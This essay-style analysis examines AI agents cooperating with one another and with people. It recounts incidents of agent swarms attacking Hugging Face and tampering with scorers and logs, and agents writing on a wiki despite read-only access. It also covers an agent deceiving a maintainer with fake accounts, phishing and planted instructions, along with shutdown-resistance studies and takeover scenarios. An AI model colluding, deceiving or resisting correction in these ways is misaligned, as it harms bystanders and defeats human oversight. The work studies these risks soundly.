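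This account comes from the company that trained the model. The independent investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, and the investigators could not run the research model themselves. Neither report compares the research model with a similar model that had no training in collaboration. That comparison would best separate the effect of training from the effect of the shared need.

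The agents' similarity probably helped them coordinate. They often understood each other's messages immediately, even when the messages seemed too short to make sense on their own. The investigators suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Similarity may also explain why so many accepted the same wrong idea about the scorer. It explains their willingness to help less well, since copies of Claude fought each other over one codebase. The agents called each other "peers", but the published excerpts do not show them reasoning that a copy would make the same choice.

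Agents also influenced each other directly. A quarter of the 100 agents that joined cited an assignment or a division of labour, and some volunteers gave in only after others had pressed them. One agent admitted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident, along with the impossible tasks and the model's persistence. Social pressure may explain why so few later agents stayed out, but it can't explain how the cooperation started, because the first agents had no crowd to follow. Many agents joined just after the attack had been shown to work, so its success may have persuaded some of them more than the crowd did.

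The most likely explanation combines these causes. The shared need gave agents a common project and a reason to look for each other, while training probably made them inclined to help more than the need required. Once the group existed, requests and assignments drew in others. The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

### Shared answers on a public wiki

A separate case, reported in September 2026, suggests that agents can start cooperating this way without unsolvable tasks. According to collusion.wiki, a website that collected the evidence, AI agents using more than 3,700 names wrote about 18,000 posts on public websites over about six weeks, mostly on a little-used German-language wiki. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write on it.

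The agents had to look up facts under time pressure, usually in five rounds. They had plenty of time for the first question, then a long break, and then as little as about a minute for each later question. In one case, the break lasted 43 minutes and the agent then had 65 seconds to answer. An agent that knew the next question in advance could use the break to find the answer. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so another agent often had the information they needed.

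The agents began posting useful links on May 24. From June 16, they messaged each other directly to ask for answers and pool their results, and they made about 13,000 edits in the following week. One agent backed up a page because the site's administrator was deleting the agents' pages. Their cooperation helped them with their tasks but created work for the administrator, who had nothing to do with the test.

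These agents had a shared need much like the one in July, since an answer was useful to every agent with the same question. But an agent that had already finished a question gained nothing by posting the answer, unless others told it about questions still to come. The site's researchers had no access to the agents' private reasoning, so the posts alone can't show whether agents shared answers hoping for help in return.

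The researchers infer that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Many had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from addresses of Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Neither fact is conclusive, because other companies use the service too and an agent can call itself anything. Addresses registered to OpenAI also visited the pages from June 21, and the agents stopped posting almost entirely the next day, which is stronger evidence.

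The researchers think these agents were distinct from the group that attacked Hugging Face, and they don't know whether the task was part of training or a test. If the agents did come from OpenAI, the two cases are not independent evidence about AI agents in general, because the same habit from training could have caused both. The messages on the wiki closely resemble the example in OpenAI's report, in which an agent offers one answer and asks for another, although that report doesn't explicitly mention the wiki.

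## Whether AI agents cooperate with people

The agents on the German-language wiki and those in the July attack helped each other in ways that harmed people. Neither group set out to hurt anyone, but the agents' needs had no connection to what those people wanted. People can have the same ties to agents that agents have to each other, such as a common goal, a need for each other's work or an expectation of favours in return, but each of these changes when one side is a person.

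### A goal that only the person knows

A developer may want an agent to have the same goal as the person it works for, but people usually can't state their goals completely. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players get the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows it down by watching the human.

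Because the human and the robot share a reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns. In an example about office supplies, a person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Someone who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that the person prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that understands this as a hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on the first two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

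But the robot has to recognize that the person is teaching. If it assumes people always do their own job as well as they can, it will misread the hint.

### Why an unsure agent leaves the off switch alone

An agent in an assistance game can also have a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

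Suppose an agent wants to replace the badly documented library in a company's program. It thinks the change has an 80% chance of gaining the company 10 and a 20% chance of losing it 10. The person in charge knows which would happen. If the agent acts at once, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 for the company. If it switches itself off, the company gets 0. If it waits for the person to decide, the person allows a good change and stops a bad one, so the agent can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is better than acting at once by 2, which is the expected damage that the person prevents.

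Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person is rational, an agent whose goal is to do what is best for that person never does worse by waiting for them to decide whether to switch it off, and does better whenever it is uncertain whether its action would be good or bad. The agent doesn't need a separate rule about obedience, because it can infer from being switched off that its action wasn't best for the person.

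But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth 8 − 10*e*, which is more than 6 only if *e* is below 20%. The table shows how the choice changes as the agent becomes more confident.

| Agent's confidence that the change is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is never wrong | Wait for a person who is wrong 5% of the time |
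|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

When a good change would gain as much as a bad one would lose, the agent should wait for the person only if it expects to be wrong more often than the person is. An agent that is completely certain has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

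Developers can't solve the problem just by making agents very unsure, because an agent with no idea what people want can't do much for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the agent can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If it had another way to learn this, it might disable the switch first, learn what the person wants and then decide for itself.

### When deference breaks down

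The agent's uncertainty also has to cover the right possibilities. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error in the agent's model of human wishes can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. For example, suppose the developers overlooked the possibility that replacing a library could do damage, so the agent believes the change is worth either 5 or 10. The agent is unsure how good the change is but certain that it is good, so if a person tries to shut it down, it can only conclude that the person is making a mistake.

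A different goal has a similar effect. Suppose the agent values only its own pass, which is worth 10 to it, and it passes whenever the change goes through. It gets 10 by acting at once and 8 by waiting, since the person will stop the change 20% of the time. If the agent also has a stake *s* in the company's result, acting is worth 10 + 6*s* and waiting is worth 8 + 8*s*. It waits only if *s* is above 1, which means it cares more about the company's result than about its own pass. A stake of 5% was more than enough to make agents share a finding, but an agent with the same stake in the company's result would still act without waiting for the person.

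Even an agent that wants exactly what the person wants may be right not to ask, if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth to both.

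| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, so the best policy includes acting without permission.

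If the agent could tell the person which code it had, the person could allow only the matching combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues show that an agent can always defer when the person can learn everything it knows. But under the best policy, an agent that can communicate a little may defer less than one that can't communicate at all. Giving the person a little more information can also reduce deference. This matters for agents that work faster than people can follow, because the person in charge will rarely know everything the agent knows.

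Today's agents are not built as players in an assistance game, so their behaviour has to be tested separately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

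Thorstad considers this weak evidence that models would resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic, since no model in the experiment was doing any harm and most of the resistance came from one model. The results also suggest that clear instructions matter a great deal, a factor the off-switch game leaves out. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which drops what it has picked up on a walk when asked, even though it is sure it wants to eat it. An agent could likewise be confident about its task and still prefer to stop when someone tells it to. Developers would then have to train that preference reliably, including for cases where the agent is sure that the person is wrong.

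### What agents need from people

Agents and people can also cooperate without a common goal if each needs something from the other. People need the work that agents do. Agents need permission from people, as when the maintainer of an open-source project decides which changes to accept. Agents also need resources, since companies pay for the machines they run on, and information, since only the users of a program know what they want from it. Finally, agents need people to do physical work, such as replacing a failed disk, at least until robots can do it.

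Some of these needs will last longer than others. An agent with better tools can find more information by itself, and better robots would reduce its need for physical help from people. But people can create a need for permission. For example, a company can decide that no change takes effect until an employee approves it, however capable its agents become.

But an agent needs a person's permission only as long as it can't get around the rule requiring it. The agent might find a password or discover that nobody enforces the rule. Even if it can't get around the rule, needing permission gives it a reason to influence the person who decides, which it could do through good work or deception.

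### Trading with a much weaker partner

Even if agents become better than people at everything, people may still have something to offer them because of comparative advantage, an idea from economics about what each side gives up to do a job.

Suppose an agent that controls a robot can do either 100 software repairs or 20 server inspections in an hour, while a person can do one of either. An inspection takes the agent as long as five repairs, but takes the person only as long as one. Both gain if the agent does two repairs for the person in exchange for each inspection. In a ten-hour day, the person does ten inspections and receives 20 repairs, instead of the ten that the person could have done alone. The agent saves half an hour and uses it to do 50 repairs, 20 for the person and 30 for itself.

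The agent benefits from cooperating only if the gain outweighs the work of dealing with the person. If it spends more than 18 minutes a day explaining the job and checking the results, it loses its 30 repairs and would do better to inspect the servers itself.

Trade can also benefit both sides without giving the person enough to live on. The agent could do the person's day of work in half an hour, so it will never pay more for that day than the half hour is worth. If machine time rents for $10 an hour, the person can earn at most $5 a day. At $100 an hour, the limit is $50. If food and housing cost $40 a day, the person can live on this work only in the second case. In general, if an agent is *k* times as fast as a person at the person's best job and its time rents for *r* an hour, the person's hourly wage can't exceed *r*/*k*.

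The outcome therefore depends on how scarce machine time remains. If companies can keep adding machines cheaply, *r* falls towards the cost of running one, while better robots raise *k*. Agents may also compete with people for electricity and land, which would raise the cost of living. Something similar happened to horses after tractors and lorries arrived. They could still pull carts, but their work often no longer paid for their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can own the machines or vote for a share of what they produce. Their living would then depend on their property or political power rather than on the agents' need for their work.

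### Would legal rights keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that trade could prevent violent conflict between people and future AI systems, but only if the law lets AI systems trade. They consider systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ somewhat from people's. Such systems would have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal by trying.

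Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. A system that expects this has good reason to resist, which gives people even more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by disabling the other first.

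They reject two apparent solutions. Threatening an AI system with punishment adds little if it already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off would help it but leave people worse off, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect that right. A peace treaty wouldn't be credible either, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue the other for breaking it.

They propose to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A system could then, for instance, trade people a cancer cure for computing power to pursue its own goals. Courts can enforce small deals like this one. With enough such deals, people and AI systems would both lose more from a war than they could gain.

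For example, suppose peace without trade is worth 30 to an AI system. An attack has a 50% chance of winning it everything it wants, worth 100, and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Attacking is then worth 50 on average, so the system attacks. Now suppose peace also brings trade worth *x* a year, and each year counts 95% as much as the year before. Trade is worth *x*/(1 − 0.95) = 20*x* in total, so peace is better when 30 + 20*x* is above 50, or when *x* is above 1. For people to keep the peace too, the same kind of calculation must favour peace for them.

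One objection is that as an AI system grows more powerful, trade has to be worth more to prevent an attack, but the system probably needs people less. If the system's chance of winning rises to 90%, for example, trade has to be worth more than 3 a year. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may keep a comparative advantage for longer than many expect, because an AI system's time could become too valuable to spend on work that people can do. They accept that a system strong enough to defeat humanity reliably might need nothing from people.

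Property could also speed up the shift in power, because a system that earns money can buy more computing time. A growing power can't easily promise to remain peaceful, as in Fearon's example of the agent about to get administrator rights, so people who foresee the shift may prefer to act early. Trade hasn't always prevented war between countries either. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

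AXRP's *44* (2025), an interview with Salib, discusses whether companies could profitably make AI systems that have rights. A company that doesn't own what its system earns has less reason to pay for training it, unless the law gives the company a share.

The model also treats all AI systems as a single player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic if the first such system consists of many copies that have the same goals and can coordinate. Copies don't always coordinate, as the three copies of Claude in one codebase showed. If the systems have different goals, some might side with people, but peace with one wouldn't bind the others.

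The proposal makes most sense if people will be unable to make AI systems accept correction. Thorstad thinks this may still be possible. If it is, there is no prisoner's dilemma to escape, and giving AI systems property would add a risk without removing one. Salib and Goldstein say that rights are not a complete solution and that today's systems are too weak for the problem to arise.

### Other agents answer faster

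Even AI agents that gain from cooperating with people may gain more from cooperating with each other. *Cooperation*, part of Dan Hendrycks's AI Safety Book, gives two reasons. People may take much longer than AI systems to return a favour. And if competition between groups leads AI systems to cooperate within their own group, they may favour other AI systems over people.

Speed matters because a returned favour is worth less if it may come too late. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being stopped in any given hour. Another agent that replies within a minute will almost certainly find it still running, but a person who replies 24 hours later has only about an 8% chance (0.9²⁴) of doing so. If the agent cares only about its own result, it has reason to help the person only if the returned favour would be worth more than 12 times what it gives up. A favour from the other agent would only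 have to be worth slightly more than what the first agent gives up.

But people and companies also have an advantage as partners, because they are still there after an agent's task has ended. A company can remember which models served it well and use them again. This affects which models spread, even if no single agent is still running when the benefit comes. Group selection can favour people for the same reason. A model that puts other AI systems before its users should lose business, as long as customers choose between models and the users notice.

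There is little evidence so far that AI models are loyal to AI systems as a group. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, models protected a human employee about as often as another AI agent. But models can favour each other without such loyalty. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) reported that language models choosing between two products, research papers or films tended to pick the one that a language model had described. With product descriptions, GPT-4 did so nearly nine times out of ten, while a small group of human judges preferred the model's version about a third of the time.

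The models in this study had no relationship with the writer to protect, and may just have favored a familiar style. But the effect on a person who writes without AI could be the same as discrimination. If a company uses agents to choose suppliers or sort job applications, that person may lose to someone who used a model to write.

### How people treat their AI partners

Cooperation also depends on what people do. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall et al., 2018) describes a learning program called S# that played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma with people, choosing its messages from a fixed list of phrases. People seldom established lasting cooperation with S# when the players couldn't exchange messages, but when they could, people cooperated with it about as often as with each other. Two copies of S# cooperated even more often, partly because S# kept its promises and people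 often did not.

People may be less willing to return cooperation from an AI agent than from a person. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played games for money with either a person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI agent to be as cooperative as a person, but they were less likely to cooperate in return and more likely to take advantage of it. They didn't distrust the agent, so making it more trustworthy would not have solved the problem.

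Both studies predate today's agents, but experiments with language models have found a similar reluctance. In 2025, Dvorak and colleagues reported an online experiment with 3,552 people in which ChatGPT made the decisions for some players' partners. Players who knew this were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative, even though a real person stood to gain or lose from their choices. The effect disappeared when players weren't sure whether they were dealing with a person or a model.

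It may also fade with experience. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues had 975 people choose partners from mixed groups of people and language-model agents. The agents were more generous than the people on average. When the experimenters didn't reveal which partners were agents, people didn't choose the agents more often, and tended to credit other people with the agents' generosity. When the experimenters labelled the agents, people avoided them at first but gradually came to prefer them, because they could see which kind of partner treated them better. Hiding that a partner is an agent may therefore help the agent at first but prevent people from learning to trust it.

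At work, unlike in these games, both sides usually have the same job to finish. In a 2025 field experiment, Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,310 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. People with an AI partner produced about 60% more per person. They sent fewer social messages and left more of the direct editing to the agent. Their text was better, but pairs of people made better images. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements online, where people saw them about five million times. Overall, advertisements from the two kinds of team did about equally well.

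The experiment is good evidence that people and agents can work together productively. It is much weaker evidence on whether agents would be willing to cooperate if their interests differed from their partners', because the agents in the experiment had nothing to gain by not cooperating.

### A maintainer who had to say yes

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, for which it needed help from a person who had no reason to give it.

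The agent had seen an internet domain in its test environment that also appeared in a real developer's email address, and wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's software would give it control of its target. To infect the software, it needed the project's maintainer to approve its change.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, then noticed that the change contained malware and warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code to look harmless, said the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and kept asking the maintainer to accept the change. It then used a second false account to pose as a user of the software who had independently reviewed the change and found it helpful.

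The agent also tried to avoid needing approval. It sent two developers emails with malicious downloads to try to get login details that would let it accept the change itself. It also hid instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant in another of his projects.

In the off-switch game, the agent learns from a refusal that its action is bad for the person, so it stops. This agent treated the refusal as another obstacle to its task. Needing consent did restrain it, because the malicious code never went in, but it also gave the agent a reason to deceive the people who could consent. Agents don't always respond to needing consent with deception. In the July attack on Hugging Face, one agent vetoed a plan to manipulate a dataset's owner.

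The agent was more helpful to other agents. AISI found that it left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts. These agents all had the same task, so the accounts were useful to all of them, while the maintainer had nothing to gain from any of them succeeding.

AISI warns against overinterpreting the case. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Seventeen involved Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, but in others the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI also can't be sure when the agent understood it was dealing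 with real people and when it believed they were part of the test.

Demir didn't realise that he was arguing with an AI agent. After two accounts contradicted him, he began to doubt his conclusion. He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and examining it with help from Claude, another version of the kind of model behind the attack.

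## What cooperation among agents means for AI takeover

In the July attack, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed a group and worked against the people responsible for them, and none of them reported it. Many AI takeover scenarios require this kind of cooperation. The attack was not itself a takeover, which would mean AIs gaining control that people couldn't take back. How much closer such cooperation brings a takeover depends on whether the group could last and what its goals would be.

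### Strength in numbers

An AI system far more intelligent than people might be able to take over alone. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that systems no more capable than people could also take over if there were enough of them and they worked together.

He based his numbers on an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the July attack. Suppose it takes 10³⁰ calculations to train a system that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run one copy. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for one year. That number is equal to about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age, and the copies could earn money to rent computers to run more copies.

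Karnofsky leaves open whether AI systems would want to attack people, but assumes they would coordinate if they did. The July attack gives this assumption some support. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who worries that AI systems coordinate better than people and act much faster. Experiments on joint work don't support a claim this general, because teams of agents often did worse than a single agent. 300 million copies might waste much of their effort in the same way, though they would waste less on work that splits into independent pieces.

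Karnofsky argues that if AI systems on all sides coordinated against people, it wouldn't help to have rival companies and governments keeping each other's systems in check, as many people expect them to. He also doubts that warning signs would be enough to prevent a takeover, pointing to revolutions, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

The change can be so sudden because a revolt, like the stag hunt, works only if enough agents join. A potential rebel stays quiet until it is confident that enough others will. Until then, a system that would join a revolt behaves like one that never would, so good behaviour is weak evidence of what AI systems would do if they had a real chance of winning.

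### Siding with each other and handing on work

A few agents could also gain influence if agents in other jobs sided with them. People already use AI agents to examine what other agents have done, as Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra did in July and August. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. According to Platformer, they could not rule out that it had lied or misled them, partly because reading the transcripts might have given it the idea of colluding. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have noticed any.

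Cotra doesn't think the model misled them deliberately. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she explained that this would be hard to tell because agents make so many ordinary mistakes that one more doesn't suggest a conspiracy. For example, suppose an honest agent overlooks an important finding 10% of the time and a colluding agent does so 50% of the time. If people initially think there is a 1% chance that an agent is colluding, one such oversight should raise their estimate only to about 5%. They would have to find three in a row to raise it to about 56%.

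The replication of the peer-preservation study suggests that agents may have no special loyalty to AI systems. But a model that gives misleading assessments to protect whoever it is assessing would also protect an agent working against people.

Agents can also hand a project on to others, so the project can outlast any of them. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel describes three successive "civilizations" of agents at OpenAI over three months. After one ended, the next emerged from what it had left behind. The second attacked Hugging Face. According to Cotra, OpenAI's report indicates that later agents, based on a different model, found earlier agents' messages and built on them. These later agents replaced the programs they were supposed to break into with their own versions, which the earlier group had tried and failed to do.

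Between July 13 and 19, agents also gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. The company stopped them quickly because their activity was so conspicuous. No outside investigator has examined this period. Patel thinks the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents left something running afterwards, but he doubts they did.

Handing on a project is much easier than keeping it secret. If each of 1,000 new agents has a 1% chance of finding the notes and continuing the work, the chance that at least one will is over 99.99%. The project stays secret only if every agent that finds the notes stays silent.

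### How Cotra gets from July to takeover

In August 2026, after the investigation, Cotra wrote that the incident felt like it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She compared it with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. In a typical case, a single agent spent minutes editing the tests that checked its code. The July agents worked together for days on plans that might have taken weeks to succeed. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, and worked to improve their internet access because it might help the group in general.

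Cotra argues that another jump of this size could make agents try hard to set up a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on a company's computers without its knowledge. In July, each agent had a fixed budget and stopped when it submitted its answer. Agents that could start other agents would no longer have these limits. She thinks the July group would probably have started other agents if it had found an easy way.

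A rogue deployment could then grow with the company. Each time the company trained a more capable model, the rogue agents could try to recruit it, and the new model could help them stay hidden. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI agents. Eventually, the rogue group might control the company and the development of future models. If governments and armed forces depended on those models by then, the group could seize power over those institutions too.

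When readers asked what she meant, Cotra explained that the 50% is her impression of how far the agents' behaviour had moved from ordinary cheating towards what a takeover would require, not a probability. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to establish a rogue deployment unless companies greatly improve their security, and she thinks it may already be possible. She did not predict a takeover in that time, and the later steps could take much longer. Cotra is unsure when AI systems will outperform human experts in every field, but she doesn't think a slower pace would necessarily help people find the rogue agents.

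The argument has several steps, so small disagreements about each one can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Suppose a takeover by this route requires five steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should put the chance of such a takeover at about 33%, while someone who gives each step 50% should put it at about 3%. The July attack is evidence mainly about the early steps, because it shows that agents will cooperate without permission and break into systems. It is much weaker evidence that agents could keep control of a company for months.

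### A passing score is not lasting power

The July agents wanted to pass a test, and most of what they did makes sense only as a way to pass it. An agent with that goal has a reason to gain control of the scorer, and perhaps of the machine it runs on, but no obvious reason to control a government. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model predicts that an agent will take resources when they help it reach its goal, but an agent that is already certain to pass gains nothing from more resources.

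Cotra answers that the purpose could change as the work passes from one group of agents to the next. The first agents might start others just to help them cheat. Among many such groups, those that happened to recruit new models and keep themselves running would last, so eventually most groups would be good at surviving, even if no agent had set out to do this. Natural selection works this way, but it needs many groups, differences that carry over from one generation to the next, and enough time. The agents at OpenAI did pass on their methods, but nobody has shown that they passed on a growing interest in their own survival.

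The shared need also ended with the task, and most of the July agents stopped running within days. But later agents can have the same need. Those at OpenAI could use the earlier group's work because they were trying to pass the same test. A company recreates the need only as long as it keeps giving agents impossible tasks. An inclination to help other agents could last longer if it came from training, as OpenAI believes it did.

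The agents' loyalty to the group also had limits. Cotra says they accepted a loss when it greatly benefited the others but not when the benefit was small. This fits a modest stake in the group better than complete devotion to it. But an agent that is about to stop running anyway gives up little by joining a revolt, so a modest stake might be enough to make it join.

The agents also made little effort to hide from people, which Cotra calls one of the most comforting parts of the incident. They barely thought about people and focused on deceiving an automated scorer. But she suspects that this depended on the research paper they had read about their test. If the paper had said that people, rather than a scorer, would check their transcripts, she thinks the agents would probably have tried just as hard to fool people.

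No experiment has tested this, because OpenAI has barred anyone from running the main model. Some indirect evidence supports Cotra's view. When one agent proposed a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, it wrote an innocent-looking description for whoever might review it. In the separate case that AISI reported, an agent running on Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to deceive a project's maintainer. These cases show that single agents will deceive a person who stands in their way, but not that hundreds of agents could keep up a deception for months, which is much harder because every agent has to avoid giving it away.

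The agents' indifference to people also had a harmful side, because an agent that never considers people won't think to warn them, though it won't plan to deceive them.

### Would a large conspiracy hold together?

Before the investigators published their findings, Patel believed that a conspiracy of AI systems would collapse as soon as one of them told someone. Drexler (2019) gave a more careful version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describing conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The table compares the main conditions that make it easier with what happened in July.

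| Condition that makes collusion easier | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Few participants | No, about 700 took part |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | Yes, it continued after one agent refused |
| Participants are similar | Yes, about 95% ran on one model |
| Participants can communicate freely | Yes, on the message board |
| Decisions are repeated, and others can see them | Yes, over several days |

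Drexler argued that collusion would be fragile among many systems that differ in their training, knowledge and aims, especially if a single defector could spoil it. The group in this incident was large, but almost everything else about it favoured collusion, so the incident doesn't refute his argument.

Having many agents protects people only if the agents decide independently. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of refusing to take part in a takeover and reporting the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. If they share one disposition, so all decide the same way, the chance is 99%. The next table gives the chance for intermediate cases, in which the agents are divided into equal groups and all members of a group decide the same way.

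| Number of groups that decide independently | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 700 | 0.09% |

Copies of one model don't always decide alike, but they can still share a weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that training left the model with no tendency to report, and that otherwise each copy independently has a 2% chance of reporting. Each copy's average chance of reporting is then 1%, yet the chance that none of 700 copies reports is about 50%. Running more copies would hardly lower that chance, because they all come from the same training.

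In July, none of the roughly 700 agents in the attack reported it. If each agent had independently had about a 0.4% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would have been about 95%. So either each agent's chance was probably lower than that, or the agents didn't decide independently. Patel now says that copies with the same prompt are "like one guy", and that he had underrated this.

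Differences between models should help more, but two models from different companies may also share a weakness. Developers train them on much of the same writing, and all eight models in the peer-preservation study sometimes protected another agent from shutdown. A conspiracy that can succeed without everyone's help may even be easier in a larger group, which has more potential conspirators. Autocrats tend to keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a small group has more trouble finding enough allies for a coup.

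Drexler's critics argue that none of this would stop AI systems much more intelligent than people. If 20 such systems would all gain by cooperating, they would find a way. Even two systems with entirely different goals could agree to remove people from power and toss a coin for control, because both might prefer an even chance of winning to being switched off.

This argument shows that the systems would have something to gain from an alliance against people, but each might also gain by siding with people against the other. A system has reason to prefer siding with people if it expects the other system to turn on it after they win. The critics reply that highly intelligent systems could predict each other's behaviour far better than people could, so they would make more reliable allies for each other.

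Drexler needs only to show that some arrangements of AI systems would make collusion fail, while his critics would have to show that highly intelligent systems would collude under every arrangement, which they haven't done. But companies may not choose the arrangements Drexler has in mind, since it is cheaper to train one model and run many copies of it.

### When AI systems fight each other

If AI systems fail to cooperate with each other, people may be safer from a joint takeover but can still get hurt. The three copies of Claude that fought over one codebase could have left the program unusable for its owner, even though they did not conspire against anyone. A conflict between systems that run power grids or weapons could do far more damage.

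Rivals that don't care about bystanders will also risk a fight too often. In the earlier example of two agents that want the same machine time, agent A could have safely demanded 60 hours. It made a bolder demand instead, which was worth 66 hours on average but had a 40% chance of leading to a fight. Suppose the machine's users also lose 100 hours of service if there is a fight. The users then lose 40 hours on average from the bolder demand, while A gains only 6.

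If A has a stake *s* in the users, the bolder demand is worth 66 − 40*s* to it, so the safe demand is better when *s* is above 6/40, or 15%. The two agents could also avoid the fight by cooperating, for example by sharing what they know about the damage each would suffer. In this case, better cooperation between AI systems would protect people.

Conflict could also lead people to give up control. If one country's AI systems can attack within seconds, a rival may decide it can't wait for a person to approve its response. Each side would hand over more decisions to AI to avoid losing to the other, although both might prefer to keep people in charge.

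### Losing control through ordinary business

People could also lose control to AI systems that don't plan to seize power and just do business with each other. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how this might happen. Companies start to use software that can do most of a manager's work. Those that don't use it fall behind, so almost all automate. The automated companies trade with each other faster than people can follow, and eventually need nothing from companies outside their network, which Critch calls the "production web".

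For a long time, people get cheap goods and have little to complain about. Regulators struggle to keep track of the companies, and even the companies' own boards can no longer tell whether they are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people realise that the companies are pursuing goals that don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production then gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

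Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate too and keep up with the faster payments, while countries with strict rules loosen them to avoid falling behind. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even though different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off usually comes back.

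If Critch is right, correcting or shutting down one AI system would not be enough, because another would take its place. He thinks people need to make individual systems care about human survival and also reduce the competitive pressure on them.

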